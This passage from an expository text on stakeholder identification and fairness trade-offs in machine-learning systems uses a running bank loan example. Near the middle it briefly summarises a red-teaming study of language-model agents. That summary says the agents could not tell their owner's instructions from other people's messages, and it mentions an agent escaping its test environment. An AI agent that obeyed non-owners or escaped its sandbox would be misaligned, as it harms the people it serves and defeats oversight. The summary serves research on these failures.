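They propose describing people by what they know. Formal knowledge comes from long study, instrumental knowledge from using tools, and personal knowledge from experience. Each kind can concern machine learning, the subject of the data, or the "milieu", meaning the physical and social surroundings in which people use the system. At the bank, the grid might look like this:

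| | Formal | Instrumental | Personal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | The mathematics of training | Using standard modelling software | Tricks learned from building earlier models |
| Lending | Credit law | Reading payment records | Having lived on a seasonal income |
| Milieu | Research on discrimination in lending | Familiarity with other automated services | A community's experience of banks |

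A data science team might fill the top row without help but have only its own members for the right-hand column. The seasonal worker knows nothing about training a model, but she can explain why her bank balance always looks alarming in October. She would rank as a novice on a scale of machine-learning expertise, because the scale leaves out that kind of knowledge.

Suresh and colleagues used the grid to classify the people described in 58 papers on making models understandable, and could describe them consistently, which is some evidence that the categories work. But a team can use the grid to notice that it lacks someone with experience of seasonal income only if the team already knows that seasonal income matters.

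### Lists written by a language model

A language model can suggest people whom a team hasn't considered. Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026), in *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*, use one to expand a short list of roles. They start with five: developers, designers, decision-makers, end users and regulators. For each role, they give the model a description of the system and ask which other stakeholders have influence over it or are significantly affected by it. They add the answers to the list and repeat the process with the longer list:

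S(t+1) = S(t) ∪ ΔS(t)

S(t) is the list after t rounds, ΔS(t) contains the roles proposed in the next round, and ∪ combines the two. At the bank, "end user" might lead to "loan applicant", which might lead to "applicant's family" and then "debt adviser".

Many proposals will be the same role under different names, so a program merges those with similar meanings. It represents each description as an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It then calculates the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. If the cosine is at least a threshold, τ, the program merges the two roles.

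The choice of τ can remove people from the list. Suppose each embedding had only two numbers, (1, 0) for "loan applicant" and (0.8, 0.6) for "past borrower". Both have length 1, so their cosine is 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8. The program would keep both roles with τ at 0.85, but at 0.75 it would merge them, and the past borrowers, who are the data subjects, would disappear from the list. Zhou and colleagues do not report which τ they used or how many roles they ended up with.

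The process stops when a round of suggestions based on the listed roles adds nobody new, or after a set number of rounds. Even if a round adds nobody, the list can still be incomplete, because a group that the model never associates with the system will stay off it however many rounds there are. A low τ also ends the process sooner, since more proposals count as duplicates.

The method resembles StakeNet, except that a language model answers in place of the stakeholders. It is much cheaper and isn't limited to people who know one another. But its suggestions come from patterns in the model's training text, so it may overlook groups that people rarely write about.

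Zhou and colleagues use the list to identify risks. The roles form a network, with links between those that suggested one another. A language model plays each role, names risks and passes them to the neighbouring roles for the next round. A program then ranks the risks by the network position of the roles that raised them. One version uses betweenness, which favours roles that connect otherwise separate groups.

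### What the tests measured

The researchers tried the method on a chatbot used for companionship and emotional support. For comparison, they used 244 risks that 45 AI practitioners had listed in eight workshops. Five outside experts rated these risks for novelty and other qualities. The researchers then matched the practitioners' risks with those from several versions of their system and from simpler uses of a language model.

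With betweenness ranking, the results depended heavily on the list of roles:

| Starting list | Expanded by the language model? | Novelty of the risks (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 general roles | No | 2.36 |
| 30 specific roles | No | 3.12 |
| 5 general roles | Yes | 3.48 |
| 30 specific roles | Yes | 3.42 |

Without the network, asking a language model once scored 2.32, and a group of simulated stakeholders scored 2.98. Expanding the list clearly helped, and a team apparently doesn't need to start with a long one. One added role, a parent, raised the risk that a young person might rely on the chatbot so much that it held back their social life. The product manager raised the less original risk that the chatbot wouldn't work with existing systems.

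The matching limits what these scores can show. Only 108 of the practitioners' 244 risks (44%) matched anything the systems had produced, and the evaluation used only those. A risk that a system produced but no practitioner had thought of therefore seems not to have raised the system's score, even though the evaluation was meant to test novelty. A team that relied on these systems alone would also have missed more than half of the practitioners' risks.

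For the second test, the researchers divided 40 young chatbot users, mostly from non-Western backgrounds, into 11 teams. Five teams received a report of risks the practitioners had identified, and six received a report of risks from the new method. Each team then worked out the chatbot's consequences, the consequences of those consequences, and so on for three levels.

| Average per team | Practitioners' risks | Risks from the new method |
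|---|---|---|
| First level | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Second level | 5.2 | 8.7 |
| Third level | 5.2 | 7.2 |
| All levels | 15.6 | 21.1 |

The teams given the new method's report also found more social, economic and environmental harms (5.6 against 2.4), though slightly fewer privacy and security problems (1.0 against 1.5). These results are encouraging if the method is used to start a discussion. But a longer list of risks isn't necessarily better, and with only 11 teams, a couple of talkative ones could account for much of the difference.

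Neither test compared the stakeholder list with a list of the people the chatbot affects. Better risks don't show that the stakeholder list is complete, because a list that includes parents could produce a very original risk and still leave out the friends whose secrets users type into the chatbot. The test of StakeNet was stronger in this respect because Lim and her colleagues could check its names against a reconstructed list.

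Researchers could run a similar test here with a system that has been in use for several years. They could give a language model only the description the system's designers had at the start, ask it to list the affected groups, and count how many of the groups that later appeared in complaints and court cases were on the list. The system would have to be one that the model hadn't read about in training.

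Zhou and colleagues recommend the method only as preparation for work with real people, and warn companies not to give its output to regulators as evidence from stakeholders. A gap in the list does less damage when the list is only preparation. If the model's list includes mental health advocates, the team has a reason to find some.

In *ECHO*, Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025) used a single prompt for the same purpose. They showed GPT-4 a handwritten list of stakeholders in a loan system and asked for a similar list for a system that screens job applicants. GPT-4 proposed 13 roles, including applicants' families and labour unions. The researchers kept four (applicants, marginalised groups of applicants, developers and the company) to make their survey of 251 students manageable.

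Neither the loan example nor the hiring list mentions data subjects. In one of the study's scenarios, the hiring system learned from the records of past employees, so those employees were data subjects. The model may have left them out because the example did. A team that uses an example in its prompt should probably include data subjects in that example, and should keep the full list even if it can survey only four groups.

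### Whom reported incidents harmed

Records of actual harm are another way to check a list. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, studied 499 publicly reported incidents involving generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video. Two of the researchers classified each incident by hand. Most of the incidents harmed people or organisations that had not used the system. Those harmed included people who appeared in fake pornography and companies that lost money to a faked recording of an executive.

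An earlier study found the opposite. Li and colleagues report that Velázquez and colleagues (2024) analysed 639 incidents involving many kinds of AI and found that the vast majority harmed the person directly interacting with the system.

Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the technology, because a person can use generative AI to make something and aim it at somebody else. Malicious use contributed to 198 of their 499 incidents, more than any other cause, whereas Velázquez and colleagues found that most harms were not malicious. A study of speech generators also found that most harms fell on people other than the user.

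This is a plausible explanation, but the studies also used different methods. Velázquez and colleagues had language models classify the incidents, and may have meant something different by "directly interacting". A refused loan applicant could count as a user or a non-user, depending on whether receiving a decision counts as interacting. People subject to such decisions may be numerous enough to affect the result.

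One of Li's coding rules probably pushed the count towards non-users. If an incident caused more than two harms, the researchers recorded only the two most severe, and they judged severity partly by the size of the group harmed, so a harm to society would tend to displace a harm to a single user. The researchers also assumed the worst case when a report was unclear about whether anyone had been hurt.

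Both studies depend on what gets reported. Fake videos of famous people are newsworthy, while companies have little reason to publicise problems they find in their own tests. The databases Li and colleagues used also define an incident as a single event, which excludes harm that builds up slowly, such as a loss of critical thinking among users.

The bank's wrongful refusals would probably not appear in an incident database, because each refused ski instructor sees only one letter and can't tell whether the model treats other ski instructors the same way. The patients in Obermeyer's study also had no way to compare their scores with other people's. Incident databases can show that a kind of person belongs on the list, but a group missing from them may still have been harmed.

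Incident reports sometimes reveal a group that earlier researchers had missed. Li and colleagues sorted the incidents into 41 kinds of harm, nearly all of which they had found in earlier research. The one new kind was the flooding of places meant for human work, such as job application sites. Several magazines, for example, closed their online submission forms because machine-written stories overwhelmed their editors. Few developers of a language model would have thought to list magazine editors as stakeholders.

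The figure of 40 harms out of 41 doesn't show how much anyone had foreseen before release, because some of the earlier classifications drew on incident reports.

### Systems without a fixed use

The loan model makes one kind of prediction for one bank, so an analyst knows that its decision subjects will be loan applicants. A general-purpose language model isn't limited to one kind of decision or one user. If a landlord asks a chatbot to compare three prospective tenants, those three people become decision subjects of a system whose developer doesn't know they exist. The landlord could easily list them, but probably doesn't think of asking the question as deploying an AI system.

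The developer also can't produce a useful list of data subjects. The bank's data subjects are the people in one database, but those of a model trained on internet text include a large share of everyone who has ever written online.

Some uses can be foreseen, however. Li and colleagues attributed only six of the incidents they studied to a developer's failure to anticipate a plausible use. The true number may be higher, because outsiders can't see what a developer anticipated. Even so, people had worried about fraud with imitated voices long before most of these incidents. Developers could have listed the likely victims of such harms before release, though protecting them was a harder problem.

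AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps with tools such as email, raise a further difficulty because they can encounter new people while they work. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks looking for weaknesses in a small group of agents built on language models. They concluded that current agents lack an explicit "stakeholder model", meaning a coherent representation of whom they serve, whom they deal with, whom their actions might affect and what they owe to each. Each agent had an owner but no reliable way to distinguish the owner's role from other people's or to decide whose interests came first.

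Suppose the bank used an agent to check applicants' payslips. Its designers could list employers as stakeholders and require the agent not to reveal that someone has applied for a loan. But this would do little good unless the agent could recognise, during an email exchange, that the person writing to it was the applicant's employer.

Shapira and colleagues were trying to make the agents fail, so their study shows that such failures can happen but not how often they do in ordinary use. They think part of the problem is structural, because a language model receives its instructions and everything else it reads in the same form. If they are right, listing more stakeholders in the agent's instructions won't be enough to solve the problem.

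An agent could also harm outsiders before release if it escaped its test environment. A list finished just before release would then come too late.

### By role, by use or open-ended

A list of roles is quick to use, and the same six headings work for many systems, whether the output is a bail decision or a driving route. The list also reminds a team to consider data subjects, whom even a careful analyst can forget. Its main weakness is that the roles are general. "Decision subject" covers every applicant to the bank, so a team using the term could miss that ski instructors might fare worse than teachers.

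Starting from a particular use gives more detail. In the UK Ministry of Justice's *stakeholder engagement process activity booklet*, a team first describes the planned system, including its setting and training data. It then considers how the system might affect individuals and communities, and identifies the groups concerned. At the bank, a team that noted the model's use of length of employment could then identify people who change jobs often, and from there seasonal workers. Describing the training data also makes it harder to overlook the data subjects.

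For a general-purpose model, it is sensible to have each user identify the people their own use affects, because a clinic can list its patients but the developer can't list those of every clinic that might use the model. This approach fails for malicious uses, since a fraudster won't carry out a stakeholder analysis. Only the developer can list the likely victims of those uses in advance.

The remaining option is to keep adding to the list after release as people complain, appeal or report incidents. Some people only become stakeholders at that point. Tomsett and colleagues note that a data protection authority usually becomes an examiner only after someone complains or asks for information, and a defendant's lawyers may become examiners only if there is an appeal. A company that keeps the list open can also learn about groups nobody expected, such as the magazine editors.

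But someone must first be harmed and then speak up. Suppose the loan model wrongly refuses 50 seasonal workers a year, and each has a 2% chance of appealing, independently of the others. The chance that the bank hears from none of them in a year is about 36% (0.98⁵⁰). If one does appeal, her case will probably look like an isolated mistake. Data subjects are even less likely to come forward, because they receive no decision to appeal and may not know the bank used their records.

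People who never used the system also tend to have the weakest means of complaint. A reporting form inside a chatbot, for example, is little help to someone without an account. Li and colleagues point out that non-users often have to rely on slow, indirect routes, such as suing the developer, and that developers therefore have little incentive to look after them.

The bank can avoid some of these problems by looking for affected groups itself. It could have a person review a random sample of refusals every month, whether or not anyone appealed. Unlike testing invented pairs of applicants, this doesn't require the bank to know in advance which group to look for. It could also let the charity for seasonal workers submit several cases together, which would make a pattern easier to see. When a new group turns up, somebody needs the authority to change the requirements or retrain the model, because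 adding the group to the list doesn't stop the refusals.

A team can also use an open list as an excuse to release a system too early, arguing that any missing stakeholders will come forward. Later reports are more useful when the harm can be undone. The bank can reconsider a refused application, although by then the seasonal worker may have borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate. Someone whose face appears in a fake pornographic video may never get every copied version removed. The team should therefore list people who could be targeted in this way before release, even though it can't yet know who they will be.

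## What happens when stakeholders' values conflict?

A complete list of the people a system affects usually includes people who want different things from it. At the bank, seasonal workers want fewer wrongful refusals and the head of lending wants fewer defaults, and reducing one tends to increase the other. A written requirement can leave this conflict unsettled. Both sides could sign a requirement to "treat seasonal workers fairly while keeping defaults low", each with a different trade-off in mind, leaving clerks to settle the conflict case by case.

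A learned system needs a numerical rate for trading defaults against wrongful refusals. If the bank approves everyone whose probability of repayment is above t, it treats one default as being as bad as t/(1 − t) wrongful refusals. That is nine refusals at a threshold of 0.9 and four at 0.8. The training objective also sets a trade-off between groups, because it gives small groups little weight. The three written rules traded refusals against defaults too, but the committee could adopt them without working out the rate.

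### Measures of fairness that exclude one another

People can also agree that a system should be fair and still want incompatible things. The best-known case is COMPAS, software that scores how likely an American defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White defendants to get a high-risk score. Northpointe, COMPAS's developer, replied that a high-risk score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups.

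Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both findings could be true of the same scores. In the data, from Broward County in Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended within two years. When the rates differ like this, an imperfect score that passes Northpointe's test cannot also have the same error rates for both groups. The proof is one equation:

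FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

For the loan model, a "positive" is a predicted default, which leads to a refusal. The terms then mean:

- p, the base rate: the share of a group's applicants who would default if they got a loan.
- PPV, the positive predictive value: the share of refused applicants who would have defaulted.
- FNR, the false negative rate: the share of would-be defaulters whom the bank approves.
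- FPR, the false positive rate: the share of creditworthy applicants whom the bank refuses, or the rate of false alarms.

The equation comes from counting applicants. Among N applicants, pN would default, and the bank refuses pN × (1 − FNR) of them. For each correct refusal, it also refuses (1 − PPV)/PPV people who would have repaid. Multiplying the number of correct refusals by this ratio gives the number of wrongful refusals, and dividing that by the (1 − p)N creditworthy applicants gives the FPR.

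Suppose 40% of seasonal workers and 20% of year-round workers would default. (These rates are far too high for a real bank, but they keep the arithmetic simple.) If PPV is 0.6 and FNR is 0.3 in both groups, the false-alarm rate is about 31% for seasonal workers and 12% for year-round workers. With 1,500 applicants from each group, the numbers are:

| | Seasonal workers | Year-round workers |
|---|---|---|
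| Would default | 600 | 300 |
| Would default, and the bank refuses them | 420 | 210 |
| Would repay | 900 | 1,200 |
| Would repay, but the bank refuses them | 280 | 140 |
| All refusals | 700 | 350 |

The head of lending could call this model fair because 60% of the refused applicants in each group would have defaulted, which makes refusals equally justified in both. A shareholder worried about losses could add that the model identifies 70% of would-be defaulters in each group. A creditworthy ski instructor would object that her risk of a wrongful refusal is more than twice that of a creditworthy teacher. The charity for seasonal workers might point out that the bank refuses 47% of seasonal workers and 23% of everyone else.

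To equalise the false-alarm rates, the bank has to let another measure differ between groups. Chouldechova calculates that equalising these rates for COMPAS while keeping PPV equal would mean missing about 70% of the Black defendants who went on to reoffend. She thinks it may be better, at least in some cases, to let PPV differ, which a designer can do by setting a separate cut-off for each group.

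Suppose the bank refuses only the 350 seasonal workers with the highest predicted risk, and 245 of them would have defaulted. It now wrongly refuses 105 of the 900 creditworthy seasonal workers, or 12%, the same rate as for year-round workers. But it also lends to 355 seasonal workers who will default, up from 180. The change prevents 175 wrongful refusals but leads to 175 more defaults, each of which hurts the borrower as well as the bank.

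The base rates used in the equation may be wrong. Chouldechova points out that crime records omit offenders whom the police never identify, so the recorded rates could be misleading if police catch offenders from one group more often. The bank's rates are also uncertain because its records leave out the people it refused.

### What voting can and cannot settle

The bank could ask stakeholders to vote on what to do. Suppose it has three options: buy another lender's records of seasonal workers, lower the threshold for everyone, or have a person review doubtful cases. Three people rank them as follows.

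| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of lending | Buy records | Lower threshold | Human review |
| Seasonal worker | Lower threshold | Human review | Buy records |
| Clerk | Human review | Buy records | Lower threshold |

Two of the three stakeholders prefer buying records to lowering the threshold, two prefer lowering the threshold to human review, and two prefer human review to buying records. The majority's preferences therefore form a cycle, and whoever sets the order of voting can decide the result. If the group first votes between buying records and lowering the threshold, then between the winner and human review, human review wins. If it first votes between lowering the threshold and human review, buying records wins the second vote.

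The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the difficulty goes beyond majority voting. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) sets out his conditions for a method of combining people's rankings. The method must accept any set of individual rankings and always produce a complete, consistent group ranking. If everyone prefers A to B, the group must too. The group's ranking of A and B must depend only on how individuals rank those two. With three or more options, the only methods that meet all these conditions copy one person's ranking every time.

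Arrow's theorem doesn't rule out reasonable group decisions, because it covers only choices among three or more options, made by methods that use only people's rankings and not how strongly they feel. Even with three or more options, majority voting works if the options lie along a line and everyone prefers those closer to their own favourite, as people might when choosing a threshold between 0.7 and 0.9. In other cases, a designer can drop one of the theorem's conditions. The Borda count, which combined the personal models at 412 Food Rescue, drops the condition that the result between A and B depends only on how people rank those two, so opinions about C can change it.

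Developers who train language models on people's comparisons make a similar choice, often without presenting it as one. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the usual training formula ranks responses exactly as a Borda count would, provided that data is unlimited and the model can assign any score. A response scores well if people usually prefer it to a randomly chosen alternative. This favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate.

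For example, an applicant refused by a bank might ask its chatbot why. The chatbot could give a frank answer that her income is too irregular, a neutral one that names the criterion and explains how to appeal, or a vague one that only apologises. Suppose 60% of raters rank these, from best to worst, as frank, neutral, vague, and 40% rank them as neutral, vague, frank. The frank answer wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the others. The neutral answer wins 40% against the frank one and 100% against the vague one. Its average of 70% gives it the highest score, even though most raters prefer the frank answer.

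Technical details can reverse this result. Halpern and colleagues report that many developers replace split votes with the majority's choice before training. Doing so here would make the frank answer win. It would also win if the set of responses included three close paraphrases of it. Either change would determine which group of raters gets the answer it prefers, though a developer might regard the change as routine data preparation.

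### How people disagree

Real people don't always disagree in the ways an analyst expects. *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models* (Yokota and Nakao, 2025) reports on 837 American crowdworkers who judged imaginary software for predicting which job applicants employers will hire. Each task listed ten applicants with their race (Black or White), their expertise (high or low), whether an employer had hired them, and the predictions of two models. The models' predictions differed for only two applicants, chosen at random.

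Each participant picked the better model 20 times. From these choices, the researchers estimated how much weight each person gave to seven measures, then grouped people with similar weights. The measures included specificity, which is the share of unhired applicants whom the model also rejects, and precision, which is the share of the model's recommended applicants whom employers hired.

| Group | People | Gave most weight to | Gave least weight to |
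|---|---|---|---|
| A | 377 | Specificity | Precision |
| B | 368 | Precision | Specificity |
| C | 41 | Recommending skilled applicants; recognising successful applicants of both races equally well | Recommending similar shares of Black and White applicants |
| D | 29 | Nothing clearly | Recommending skilled applicants; recognising successful applicants of both races equally well |
| E | 22 | Recommending similar shares of Black and White applicants; specificity | Recognising successful applicants of both races equally well |

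The 745 people in groups A and B, 89% of the total, showed no clear preference about any measure of fairness. The other 92 had clear preferences but disagreed about which kind of fairness mattered. Yokota and Nakao warn against averaging everyone's weights because doing so would largely erase the views of these 92 people.

The split between A and B is less convincing. Specificity and precision both fall when a model recommends someone whom employers rejected, so 20 choices can hardly separate a preference for one from a preference for the other. What Yokota and Nakao call counterfactual fairness just counts the skilled applicants whom the model recommends, so a preference for it could reflect a wish for competent staff. The data, collected in December 2022, also came from an unusual group, since about 95% of participants said they had built at least one machine-learning model.

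*EARN Fairness* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2024), a smaller study, asked 18 people with no background in AI to explore a credit-rating model and rank eight measures of fairness. Seven put conditional statistical parity first, which means equal chances of loan approval for people who are alike in relevant ways, such as savings or employment. Six chose counterfactual fairness, meaning that an applicant's result would stay the same if only her age, gender or status as a foreign worker changed. Five chose consistency, or similar results for similar people. (Two participants had joint first choices.) Nobody put equality of approval rates first, although researchers use that measure more than any other.

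Some researchers look for disagreement without asking any stakeholders. *Who Sees the Risk?* (Yadav, Gajcin and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to list stakeholders for three imaginary systems, then used a program built on language models to judge which risks applied to each stakeholder. The study counted a conflict whenever the program's answers about a risk differed between stakeholders. This happened for 20 of 30 risks in fraud detection, 10 of 47 in medical diagnosis and 14 of 25 in self-driving vehicles.

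Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that no human stakeholders took part, so these figures don't measure how often real people disagree. The definition of conflict also easily produces high figures. A program that flagged a risk at random for each of nine stakeholders, with a 5% chance each time, would report a conflict about 37% of the time. Different answers needn't mean that values clash, because a surgeon and a patient can face different risks and agree about both. The method could still suggest questions for real interviews, such as whether human review makes an error acceptable.

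### Weights and minimum standards

One way to settle a conflict is to give each value a weight and choose the system with the best total. This requires stakeholders to say how much of one value they would give up for another. The bank's separate cut-off for seasonal workers replaces 175 wrongful refusals with 175 defaults, so it is an improvement for anyone who considers a wrongful refusal worse than a default. Many people would find such comparisons hard to make, and some would find them offensive.

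A program can instead calculate weights from people's rankings, but the formula affects the result. When Luo and colleagues gave three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third, conditional statistical parity scored highest with 36 points, followed by consistency with 23 and counterfactual fairness with 21. Counting only first choices would have put counterfactual fairness ahead of consistency. Luo and colleagues are wary of such scoring because it applies more technology to a partly social problem.

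Minimum standards are easier for people to set, because they only have to say what they would refuse to accept. In the lung-disease workshop, for instance, the rule was that the most cautious advice prevails, so good results on one scale could not cancel out a worrying result on another. At the bank, stakeholders could set a maximum gap between groups for each measure of fairness.

People with no AI training seem to want strict limits on unfairness. In *I think this is fair*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025) had 26 such people choose which characteristics to protect in a credit-rating model, how to measure fairness for each, and how much unfairness to allow. For the most popular combinations of characteristic and measure, they allowed average deviations of about 3% to 6%, compared with the 10% or 20% common in expert practice. Nine said the measures took considerable time and effort to understand.

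Strict limits may be impossible to meet together. Suppose the bank's results for year-round workers stay the same, and stakeholders want PPV, FNR and FPR for seasonal workers to be within five percentage points of the year-round figures. Within those limits, the equation gives the lowest FPR when PPV is 0.65 and FNR is 0.35, but that FPR is 23%, above the limit of about 17%. With a tolerance of ten points, a PPV of 0.7 and an FNR of 0.4 give an FPR of 17%, which is within the limit of 22%, though the bank would still have to find a model that performs this well. If no model meets every standard, stakeholders have to relax one or decide which takes priority.

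### Deliberation

Stakeholders can also discuss a conflict before anyone quantifies it. To guide such discussions, *Towards a multi-stakeholder value-based assessment framework for algorithmic systems* (Yurrita, Murray-Rust and colleagues, 2022) arranges eleven values in a circle like Schwartz's, with conflicting values opposite each other. Privacy, security and performance are opposite transparency and explainability. Fairness, non-discrimination and respect for the public interest are opposite contestability (being able to challenge a decision), human control and human agency.

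A team using the framework chooses the values that matter for its system, breaks them into criteria, and decides what would show that the system meets each one. It then identifies the stakeholders and finds a suitable way to inform each group. In an imaginary example, a team is building a model that accepts or refuses applications for life insurance. The team could explain a refusal by comparing the applicant with people in the training data, but this could expose those people's medical records. The developers and auditors would study the model with technical tools, while doctors, insurance experts and applicants would get explanations in plainer language.

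The example stops before anyone decides how much privacy to give up. Yurrita and colleagues acknowledge that informing people doesn't by itself resolve a trade-off and that they have not yet tested the framework across different cases. The circle also has only one place for fairness, so it would not show the conflict between the head of lending and the ski instructor, who both want a fair model.

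In the *EARN Fairness* study, Luo and colleagues had participants negotiate how to measure fairness. They divided them into three teams, deliberately mixing people with different preferences, and asked each team to agree unanimously. One team voted to narrow the options and then split evenly between conditional statistical parity and counterfactual fairness. In another, everyone explained their choices, but nobody changed their mind. The third held a debate, which a few members dominated.

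All three teams eventually agreed to combine measures. Two would check conditional statistical parity first and keep measures of individual fairness as a backup, which one participant suggested using when somebody complained. The third would check counterfactual fairness first. These agreements are encouraging, since the teams reached them in about an hour without help from the researchers. But like the vague written requirement, they leave an engineer to decide what to do when improving one measure makes the other worse, and the study did not test a model against the combined measures. The participants were also all potential applicants, so nobody argued for the lender.

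### Separate systems, or none

When stakeholders want different things, designers can sometimes give them different versions of a system. This works best when one person's version has little effect on anyone else. For example, a bank's chatbot could give some refused applicants frank answers and others neutral ones, and the bank would only have to ask which they preferred.

Separate cut-offs for loans would require seasonal workers to tell the bank which group they belong to, and year-round workers to accept a stricter standard. The bank might refuse a teacher with an 80% chance of repaying but lend to a ski instructor with the same chance. One of Luo's participants objected to group measures because they could favour one of two people with identical incomes. If the groups were defined by race or sex, separate cut-offs could also be illegal.

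A separate loan for seasonal workers may be better than a separate cut-off. If they default mainly because repayments fall due when they have no income, the bank could collect repayments only in winter. Suppose this reduced their default rate from 40% to 20%. With the same PPV and FNR as before, the false-alarm rate would be 12% in both groups, and the measures of fairness would no longer conflict. To design such a loan, the bank would need to ask stakeholders why people default.

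The last option is not to build the system. Yurrita and colleagues include it under respect for the public interest, which requires a team to ask whether the technology is desirable. Choosing this option involves asking stakeholders what should happen instead, and somebody needs the power to stop the project. Not building the system can end the conflict if nobody needs its decisions, as with some of the imaginary AI systems for prayer.

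But the bank still has to decide who gets a loan. Chouldechova's equation applies to any yes-or-no decision, whether it comes from a model, a written rule or a clerk. If the bank went back to its three rules, creditworthy seasonal workers could still be more likely to be refused than other creditworthy applicants, and the bank might never calculate the difference.

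## Does involving stakeholders change what gets built?

A bank that talked to seasonal workers might learn that they need winter repayments more than a different threshold. It is harder to establish whether real companies have such conversations and then build something different. Ideally, a researcher would compare what a team planned before it asked anyone with the finished system, but hardly any study does this. Most record whom teams asked, when and about what, which at least indicates how much the answers could have changed the system.

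### Whom companies ask

Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, compared the goals for involving stakeholders in official guidance with what companies do. They read 56 documents from 29 organisations, including UNESCO, the OECD and Amnesty International, and left out guidance from private companies. Twenty-six organisations wanted involvement to shift some power over decisions to the people affected, and the same number wanted it to teach developers about the setting in which a system would operate. Others hoped to anticipate risks (22), build public understanding and trust (16) or open systems to public scrutiny (15).

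The researchers then surveyed 130 people who work on AI systems and interviewed ten of them. Respondents answered most questions about one system they had worked on, so that they would describe what happened rather than what they considered good practice. Their most common reasons for involving stakeholders were to understand their needs (58%) and concerns (52%) and to make the system easier to use (48%). Only 11% wanted to give the people affected by the system a say.

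| Group | Said the system affects it | Involved it | Involved it, among those who said the system affects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical end users | 75% | 58% | 60 of 97 |
| Affected people who don't use the system | 32% | 11% | 6 of 42 |
| The general public | 28% | 4% | 3 of 37 |

Kallina and colleagues tested whether respondents were more likely to involve a group if they expected the system to affect it. They found no statistically significant difference for any group and concluded that expected impact and involvement are independent. The numbers are too small to support that conclusion. Of the 37 respondents who expected an effect on the public, three (8%) involved the public, compared with two (2%) of the 93 who did not expect one. This difference could be real or due to chance. It is safer to say that more than nine in ten of the respondents who expected their system to affect the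 public did not involve it.

The sample can't represent AI developers in general. The researchers recruited through their own online networks and through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies. Of the respondents, 82% were men, 84% lived in Europe, and more than three quarters had worked on AI systems for three years or less. Newcomers may not know whom their company consulted before they arrived, which would make involvement look rarer than it was. But the recruitment material mentioned stakeholder involvement, so it probably attracted people who cared about the subject, and other companies may involve stakeholders less.

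### When companies ask

Respondents mostly involved outsiders by having them test prototypes (42%) or test how easy the system was to use (41%). Eight of the ten interviewees confirmed that most outside involvement came late. None described working out the system's purpose with its users or anyone else it affected. Nearly all said their own or a customer's management had set the purpose, and only three had checked it with outsiders afterwards.

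At the bank, this would be like asking applicants to test the online form after the data scientists had chosen full repayment as the target label. Their feedback could make the form clearer, but the model would still reject the same people.

Late involvement also suits managers who don't want their plans questioned. Eight interviewees said that what they learned from stakeholders could conflict with their company's commercial interests, and seven said the same of the beliefs of managers or colleagues. One interviewee had found serious risks to a vulnerable group, but management responded only to the possibility of bad publicity. He also described pressure to "try and get the answers that we want".

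For *Going public* (2023), Groves, Peppin and colleagues interviewed nine practitioners at commercial AI labs and three outside experts between September 2022 and January 2023. One practitioner recalled being told to "go back and get a different answer" from participants. Most interviewees approved of public participation but couldn't say much about their own company's use of it, even though the researchers had mostly chosen people with an interest in the subject. Participation was expensive, nobody was specifically responsible for it, and companies saw little benefit in publishing what they learned. One interviewee said that five years of bad headlines about the industry had affected neither share prices nor revenue.

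These interviews are out of date in one respect, because Anthropic and OpenAI have both since asked the public how their models should behave. Groves and colleagues also found that participants gained no power to decide, and this was still true in the later exercises.

### Projects that set out to involve people

Academic projects that call themselves participatory ought to do better, because involving people is part of their purpose. For *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), Delgado, Madaio and colleagues examined 80 papers about such projects and interviewed 12 of the people who wrote them.

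| What happened in the project | Projects (out of 80) |
|---|---|
| Stakeholders helped to shape the user interface | 80 |
| Project leaders chose the participants | 74 |
| The same people took part more than once | 18 |
| Stakeholders helped to shape the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Stakeholders commented on the type of model, its inputs, its objective or its threshold | 8 |
| Community members took part from start to finish | 3 |
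| Stakeholders could rule out using AI | 0 |

The zero in the last row partly reflects how the researchers chose the papers. They collected papers about the design of AI systems, so they would have missed cases where a community talked a team out of using AI. The two rows with eight projects are more informative. The objective and the threshold are two of the four places where values enter the bank's loan model, and nine in ten of these projects gave stakeholders no say in either.

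The interviewees knew they were falling short. "When I say participatory, I mean two hours," one said, and argued that two hours was better than nothing. Another had started with the people who were easiest to contact and so left out those the project was meant to benefit. Academics needed to publish quickly and couldn't count on funding for long relationships, while people in companies had to fit participation to targets set by senior management. Many projects replaced stakeholders with people who spoke for them or models that imitated their choices.

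In *Power and Public Participation in AI*, Corbett, Denton and Erete (2023) placed recent research on Arnstein's ladder. They found that most researchers informed or consulted participants instead of sharing control with them. They also found that researchers often write in ways that make it hard to tell how much power participants had.

Mushkani's *Voices in the Loop* (2026), a catalogue of 131 projects, gives a more favourable picture. Participation occurred most often in defining the problem, evaluating the system and governing it, and less often in developing or training the model. But Mushkani included a project only if public documents described a way for stakeholders to influence decisions. That rule excludes much of what Delgado and colleagues counted, so the difference doesn't mean that practice has improved since 2023. He also searched mainly in English and German and concentrated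 on public, civic and humanitarian work, so the catalogue provides little information about banks.

Both collections agree that people rarely take part in building the model itself.

### Turning what people say into a model

Some of the reasons are practical. *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) reports interviews with 18 "participation brokers", who bring people into machine-learning projects and turn their contributions into something developers can use. The researchers looked for projects that peers considered genuinely collaborative, so these brokers were unusually committed.

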